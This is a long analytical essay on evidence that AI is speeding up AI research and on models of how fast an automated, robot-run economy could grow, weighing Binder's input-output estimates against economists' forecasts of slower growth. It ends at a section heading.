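The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

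The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

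Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it takes perhaps ten times as much research labour, with wide uncertainty. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because it also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

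Anthropic's staff informally reported about a 12-fold gain from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. Earlier reports were lower. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in its own research, and noted that both reports urged caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* found that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the code figure implied a more than twofold gain for individual researchers.

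If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in research labour yields only about twice the progress, and sustaining that pace requires ever larger increases. An intelligence explosion is still possible, since better models may provide the extra labour. Cotra calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

A single doubling of the pace could also come from a one-time change in training method. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress made a similar jump in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and progress was roughly linear before and after. Anthropic might therefore have sped up because it adopted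 the same training method about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR had internal evidence that these outside analyses lacked, but a one-time jump would fit much of the public data.

In November OpenAI published another kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the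 nine months to November than in the three years before February.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. If so, the slow years exaggerate the contrast, and the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the trend. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's models still became far more capable over those years through later stages of training.

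Pretraining loss also leaves out those later stages, as Kaplan emphasised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) when publishing Anthropic's own figures. Two broader capability indices do not show the same break in trend. METR suggested on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

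The evidence makes it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research, but it doesn't yet show growth that keeps accelerating. Accelerating first also hasn't secured a lasting lead so far. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and pulled ahead of its competitors for a while, but Anthropic sped up more than a year later, caught up, and by nostalgebraist's reading of the data has since taken the lead.

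## How fast could an automated economy build more of itself?

With today's production methods, a fully automated economy could probably double its physical output every one to two years if it reinvested nearly everything, and every two to four years if people consumed about half. Today's economy would first need several years of retooling. These estimates rest mainly on the work of Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The speed of physical growth matters because outgrowing the world takes power stations, factories and robots as well as AI, and those cost more to copy than software.

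Binder counts physical output, such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Prices would shift so much during a boom like this that GDP might grow at quite a different rate.

### The fastest possible growth

*The AI industrial explosion*, the first part of Binder's series, combines two kinds of US government data for 398 industries. Input-output tables record what industries buy from each other, such as how many dollars of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the input-output tables from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years.

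In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann published a way to calculate the maximum growth rate of such an economy if it reinvests everything it makes. For example, an economy might have one industry that makes machines and another that makes electricity. To produce $100 of machines a year, the machine makers need $80 of machines in their factories and $20 of electricity. To supply that electricity, the power companies need $120 of generating equipment, which they buy from the machine makers. The economy therefore owns $200 of equipment and adds $100 a year, so it grows by 50% a year.

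It can keep up that rate only if both industries grow together. Of each $100 of new machines, $40 has to go to factories and $60 to power stations. If everything went to factories, they would soon run short of electricity. If the owners replace all their workers with $20 of robots and computers, the economy needs $220 of equipment to produce the same $100, and its growth rate falls to about 45%.

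With many industries, the condition for balanced growth is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the inputs each one uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each one must own. Only one value of the growth rate g allows every industry to have positive output and grow at the same rate. Binder adds two industries to the 398, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Every other industry buys from them in proportion to its wage bill.

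Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it and shows the result. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.56 a year means output rises 75% in a year.

| Assumption | Growth rate, current plant use | Doubling time | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
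| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half of output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The round-the-clock figures still allow for maintenance and tool changes. With no downtime, the last two growth rates would be 0.95 and 0.57. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between round-the-clock operation and that theoretical maximum.

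Replacing workers costs little in this model because robots pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost nonstop, so at $30 an hour it would earn back its price in six weeks. Full-size humanoids cost much more today, though the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500.

In Binder's model, round-the-clock growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 when robots are ten times as expensive and each worker requires ten times as much computing. This contradicts his later claim that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not affect growth significantly. Computing requirements could also be more than ten times higher, since the estimate he uses for matching a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

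### Minerals and energy

Rapid growth would push miners into poorer deposits. Copper is probably the most important example. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. The average ore has already fallen from 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5%. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that mining a ton would take 1.4 times as much equipment if the world economy were twice its current size, and 3.3 times as much if it were ten times its current size. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is plentiful. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that poorer metal ores would slow growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

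Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable. Doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and a fivefold expansion would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer still, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because clean power takes more equipment. At projected 2030 costs, Binder's round-the-clock rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. The allowance for mining and fuel in the table above is supposed to cover the switch to renewable energy too, but it lowers growth only to 0.70, about the same rate as with solar panels and no batteries. With nuclear or battery-backed solar power, and the same proportional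 loss from construction lags, growth would be around 0.4 a year. Output would then double every 1.6 to 1.8 years with full reinvestment, and every three to four years if people consumed half.

How much resource limits matter depends on the share of world output the leader reaches. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows while all other economies stay the same size. When it reaches half of world output, the world economy is only 1.5 times its present size, and there is enough oil for that. At 90%, the world economy is 7.5 times its present size, so the leader would have had to replace oil long before then. At 99%, it is 75 times its present size, while Binder's mineral estimates stop at ten times. Resource limits probably wouldn't stop a country from passing half, but these estimates can't show whether it could reach 99%.

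### Construction time

A half-built factory produces nothing, and the delay loses more growth when the rest of the economy is growing fast. In an economy that doubles every ten months, a machine that waits two years for its building misses more than two doublings. Builders install materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. The figures in the table assume an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

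Factory construction times differ between countries. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if funding were unlimited. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though companies there could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after groundbreaking.

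In Binder's model, the growth rate is about 0.70 with six-month construction and about 0.59 with two-year construction, before accounting for depletion or consumption. If this gap of 11 percentage points, which comes from building speed alone, lasted, the faster-building country would go from a quarter of world output to half in about ten years. Robot crews might shorten construction everywhere, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for permits.

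### Saving and reinvestment

Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could usefully reinvest far more of its output, because its owners could build the workers to staff each new factory. How much they would reinvest is one of the least certain parts of the estimate. The last row of the table uses a standard economic formula that weighs present against future consumption, which implies reinvesting about half of output.

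A difference in saving alone could let one country outgrow another. Binder imagines two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, so the second grows at 0.40. After two years, the first produces a little more than twice as much as the second.

By the same arithmetic, if a country with a quarter of world output reinvested everything while the rest of the world reinvested half, it would reach half of world output in under three years and 99% in about 14. It wouldn't need better technology or a head start, so the leader in AI could lose to a country willing to consume less. China has long saved a much larger share of its income than the United States.

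No country can reinvest all its output, because people need to consume some of it. But a government could get close by holding living standards at today's level, so that consumption became a smaller share of output each year as the economy grew. In one of Binder's simulations, the reinvested share passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder expects rivals to reinvest heavily too, to stay competitive, which would narrow the gap. Investors could also move their savings to whichever country offered the best returns.

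### Retooling today's economy

All these growth rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. The United States has many restaurants, offices and houses but makes few machines. Machinery is 1.1% of American output and would be about 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to almost 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

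Binder modelled the changeover with a simplified set of 71 industries, assuming that robots capable of replacing all workers became available at once. In the model, machinery and metals production doubles within months because so little of it exists now. Electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly because they are already a large industry and expanding them takes a lot of equipment. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses utilities as the best single indicator of the economy's size.

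| Share of output reinvested | Construction lag | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | None | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

All four cases assume round-the-clock operation and consumption that never falls below today's level. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy makes far more of the machinery and metal needed for expansion. Scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

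Retooling weakens the advantage of a short head start. In the fastest case, a country's output reaches eight times its starting level after 4.9 years. If one of two equal countries starts six months earlier, the other's output will have grown nearly sixfold by the time the leader's has grown eightfold. With a two-year head start, the leader's output would be about three times its rival's at that point. A short lead would matter more if better technology made growth speed up again later.

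In Binder's simpler model of a separate robot-run sector, total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. For the United States, 0.1% of GDP is roughly $33 billion a year, which a single large company could afford. But a country that started slowly could lose the race to rivals that invested more.

### From human workers to robot factories

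Binder's growth rates level off because he assumes technology stays the same. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider how growth might speed up as technology improves. They describe the paper as a rough research note and divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch them work and advise them, while other systems planned production across whole industries. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive, and the manual workforce would double as people left office jobs.

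A tenfold increase in output looks too high. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, but some of them just have better locations or can charge higher prices. Binder estimates from American plant data that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could close perhaps a third of that gap. Ten times the output would also require more steel and electricity than existing plants can produce.

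The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year or less. One of their methods is to compare the value that American manufacturers add each year with the value of their equipment. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might shorten. The other is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its own cost. A simple calculation gives five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises this to one to two years, and assuming that AI also replaces the engineers and managers lowers it to about a year. The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

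Growth speeds up in this stage because manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the robot population can grow twice as fast. Across the economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. One investment firm puts the figure for robots at one doubling. For computer chips, it is a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

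Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling about every six weeks. Binder's constant one-year doubling time would give a 38-fold increase over the same period. Whether growth accelerates depends heavily on these learning rates, which come from industries that grew far more slowly and employed people throughout.

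The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Forethought suggests, mainly by analogy with living things, that these machines could eventually double in number in days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but rats only make more rats, and they need food that other organisms produce. A self-copying economy would also have to make its own chips, mines and power stations. The case for days or weeks is much weaker than the case for a year, which rests on measurements of existing factories.

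### How many robots are there today?

Robot production is still tiny compared with what these models require. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, while production of robotic arms, the most established type of industrial robot, was on course to take eight years to double.

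Humanoid robot shipments kept growing in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reported more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and projected over 50,000 for the whole year. The market-research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

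Most of these robots aren't doing the kind of work that would start an industrial explosion. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. Even if each of this year's 50,000 robots could do the work of four people, as Binder assumes for future robots, they would replace just 200,000 workers.

Chinese companies are best placed to expand humanoid robot production. They made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). If AI good enough to run robots appeared in an American laboratory tomorrow, most of the factories able to build humanoids would still be in China.

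IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030. Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They concluded the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The tightest constraint is precision gearboxes for the joints, since current world production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they do not account for robots building robots. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years, which would require production near the top of the plausible range.

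Some estimates are much higher. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd calculated that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make around a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The calculation is based on weight, with a 50% allowance for losses in conversion. But the gearbox shortage shows why weight is a poor guide, because a car plant has plenty of steel but few of the parts needed for a robot's joints. According to the version of the essay published by 80,000 Hours, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion without the car plants would take 17 years of annual doubling, before any help from AI.

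### Objections to the models

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can show how fast machines could make more machines, but not whether anyone will build robots good enough to run a mine or a steelworks.

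Binder argues that such robots would follow from AI that could do all remote work, because controlling machines has always been harder than building them. Human operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons use them to operate today. This is a good reason to think the hardware is close. It is weaker evidence that the robots would be cheap and reliable enough, since people have mostly used remote control in places too dangerous to enter, and an industrial explosion would need machines that beat ordinary workers at ordinary jobs.

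The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* states that expanding the capital stock tenfold in ten years would be far too expensive with today's technology. Binder's economy does it in about four years at round-the-clock rates, once it has the right industries and reinvests everything. The two differ mostly because Binder combines today's production methods with an unlimited supply of cheap workers, which today's technology can't provide.

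The transition model also has a planner who knows exactly which industries will run short and directs investment to them years ahead. Real companies have to guess, and few would build power stations for robot factories that don't exist yet. Governments have sometimes done the planner's job in wartime. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with massive government funding. A country whose government can direct investment on that scale might retool faster than one with better AI.

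*The AI industrial explosion* treats the United States as a closed economy. It assumes that American plants could make the chips that American companies now buy from Taiwan, and that the country never runs out of imported minerals. Treating the economy as closed is reasonable for the world as a whole but a serious simplification for a single country trying to outgrow the rest. Binder ran a coarser version of the model for 18 rich countries, not including China, and got an average growth rate of 0.54 a year with free labour, after excluding Britain and Ireland for unreliable data. The results ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, a gap that more likely reflects differences in how statisticians value factories than a real difference in how fast the two economies could grow.

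Assuming that production methods stay fixed probably underestimates how fast the economy could grow. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save on wages, which makes little sense once labour is cheap. When Binder let industries choose among current and older American methods, some of them from 1947, the doubling time with full reinvestment fell to between four and eight months. The older methods used more workers and less equipment, so each dollar of equipment could reproduce itself sooner. By the same reasoning, poorer countries with labour-intensive industries might be able to grow faster than rich ones after automation, but Binder couldn't find detailed enough data to test this.

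## Why do many economists expect much slower growth?

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth over the next decade or two, even if AI keeps improving rapidly. They argue that an economy needs many kinds of work at once, so whatever AI can't do, or people don't want it to do, limits total output. They also forecast GDP, which can rise slowly even while physical output, the measure Binder uses, doubles every year.

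### Five conditions for explosive growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, more than double the current rate. They call the uncertainty enormous and make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

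Nothing in standard growth theory rules out an explosion. Once machines can replace workers, a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce one. Moll and Imas doubt that a real economy would behave this way, because all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
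4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The last condition looks too strict, since Binder's model produces fast growth with no new technology at all.

The third condition is more of a problem for consumer economies than for governments that want power. Imas asks in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* who would buy the output if AI did most of the work and wages collapsed. Firms that expected weak demand might stop investing, and the economy could shrink. Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. If machines did all the fishing and harvesting, the owners might not want to eat everything the machines could provide. But owners can spend their income on more machines, and a government can order power stations and weapons regardless of what consumers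 buy.

Moll and Imas also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time would require growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase would require 16.6%. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people 100 times as rich as today. This question helps catch careless forecasts, but people's sense of what is plausible comes from economies in which workers were scarce.

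Moll has bet on slower growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho will pay $240,000 if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. If it doesn't, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will pay them $60,000. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. At these odds, MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such a boom is above 20%. Moll would also win if the economy grew by 12% every year, so the bet doesn't distinguish Moll's baseline from a fairly extreme boom.

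### Weak links

The second condition, continued spending on what AI automates, builds on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that sectors where productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI. They found that growth could stay steady even if machines did nearly everything, and that the same effect could prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

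Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how strong this effect is. Their model divides the economy into tasks that either people or machines can do, and combines them like this:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and every one is essential. Even infinite amounts of most tasks would leave total output finite, because the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), sets σ at 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value.

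With σ at 0.5, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose AI automates tasks that make up a share s of today's spending. If machines then do M times as much of those tasks as before, and people do H times as much of the rest, output relative to today is:

Y = 1 / (s/M + (1 − s)/H)

If AI automates 20% of tasks and machines do 100 times as much of that work, output rises by only 25%, which is an extra 2.3% a year over ten years. Making those tasks free would add almost nothing more.

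This assumes that workers replaced by machines do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would rise by 56%, or 4.6% a year for ten years. The table shows output relative to today's level of 1 as AI automates more of the economy, treating the automated tasks as free and unlimited.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to other tasks |
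|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |

Most of the gain from automation comes late in the process. Automating the first half of the economy raises output two- to fourfold, while going from 80% to 95% raises it another 4- to 16-fold. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of weak links. So forecasts of slow growth could still look right when AI does half of all work, and growth could then speed up quickly.

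Jones and Tonetti based their estimates on American history. Since 1950, machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Most productivity growth, meaning growth in output that extra workers and equipment can't explain, came from handing more tasks to machines. It would have been 87% lower if firms had stopped doing so in 1950.

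In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Income can't actually become infinite, but the result shows that weak links slow explosive growth without necessarily preventing it.

These numbers are still quite uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated machines' advantage at 5 points or more in a January version of the paper, then lowered it to 3 in March. They also relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic.

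Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed way, but companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no AI that improves itself and no stock of digital workers that can grow separately from the human workforce. These are fair criticisms, and each omission probably makes the model's growth too slow. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

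### Why physical output can double while GDP rises less

To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. When a product becomes very cheap, people usually buy more of it but spend less on it overall, so further increases in its output add less to GDP growth.

Suppose machine-made goods are 20% of spending and their output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. With σ again at 0.5, this happens:

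| Year | Machine-made goods | Their share of spending | GDP growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 13% |
| 2 | 4 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8 | 3% | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 32 | 1% | 3% |

After five years the country makes 32 times as many machine-made goods, but its GDP is only 37% larger, and 10 percentage points of that growth would have happened anyway. If people instead kept spending 20% of their income on these goods however cheap they became, GDP would grow by about 17% every year. This is why the second condition matters so much to Moll and Imas.

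The share is less certain to shrink for machines than for consumer goods. Investment also counts toward GDP, and in an economy that reinvests most of its output, machines are bought mainly by people who already own machines. Their spending needn't fall as machines get cheaper, because each new machine adds to their income. Demand for consumer goods may also hold up for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

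GDP could therefore be a poor guide to whether one country was outgrowing the others. If a country with a quarter of world output went through the five years in the table while the rest of the world grew by 2%, its share of world GDP would rise to just 29%. Its rivals would probably worry more about the 32-fold increase in what its factories could make, especially if that included drones and missiles.

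Measured growth can also miss improvements in people's lives. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* explains that changes in what people consume can make everyone much better off while slowing GDP growth, so slow GDP growth alone would not show that AI had changed little.

### Can human work hold back machine production?

Binder accepts that cost disease is real and that people may always want human babysitters and singers. But a steelworks needs neither, so their scarcity doesn't limit how fast machines can make more machines. For Binder, the weak links that matter are inside industry, such as a repair that no robot can do.

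Even these might leave room for a lot of growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Binder's 20-fold figure is lower than the 400 in the earlier table because Binder assumes that every task has to increase in step. Growth of 20-fold would take a country from a quarter of world output to 87% if output elsewhere didn't change.

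Displaced workers may not be able to do the missing task, which weakens this reply. A former accountant can't quickly become a specialist who repairs chip-making equipment. Binder expects AI to take over the remaining tasks before they become a serious limit. That is plausible for most industrial work but less so for tasks that the law reserves for people. The reply also applies only to an economy that has already automated 95% of its work, and economists who expect slow growth mostly doubt that any country will get that far soon.

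In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most unlikely to be decisive and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Three years later, Moll and Imas raise several of the same objections to explain why growth will probably stay in single digits.

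### How fast can institutions adopt AI?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and persuade insurers to pay for it.

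Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder expects AI systems to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like trains or cars, because firms can give them a job without reorganizing around them, and notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with a sudden influx of workers.

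A few years' delay in adopting AI matters a great deal to which country outgrows the others. Adoption could take longer than the leading AI developer's entire lead, which might be only months. A country with slightly worse AI but a government willing to override objections could therefore automate first. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the factories, and that if the United States refused them while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

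### The range of forecasts

Published forecasts differ by more than a factor of 100. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP growth reaches 18% a year. Some of the difference comes from simple inputs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024 as the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, but with different input values. He estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth a year, while they estimated 0.7. Binder objects that Acemoglu's calculation essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade.

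People who work in AI tend to expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30% or more. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work fastest.

Economists at Anthropic's own institute give a wide range. Korinek and colleagues calculated the effect of three levels of AI progress on the American economy by 2030, without saying how likely each one is:

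| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

MacAskill's side would probably win the bet in the extreme scenario, even though the model covers only office and professional work, not robots, and leaves out much of the feedback from AI research that could accelerate growth. But the 15.4% rate is for a single year of very rapid adoption, and nothing in the model shows that it would last. The result also depends on how easily the economy can supply more capital. GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21% higher than without AI if capital is scarce, and 43% higher if it is unlimited.

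Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Putting each person's answers into the model gave a median growth rate of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The public seems to expect slightly more growth than Moll and Imas do, though few respondents were thinking about GDP when they answered.

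Other models show how much growth forecasts can depend on a single assumption. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gets one figure or the other depending on how saving responds to automation. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may disagree less about AI than about what they already considered normal.

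### American growth so far

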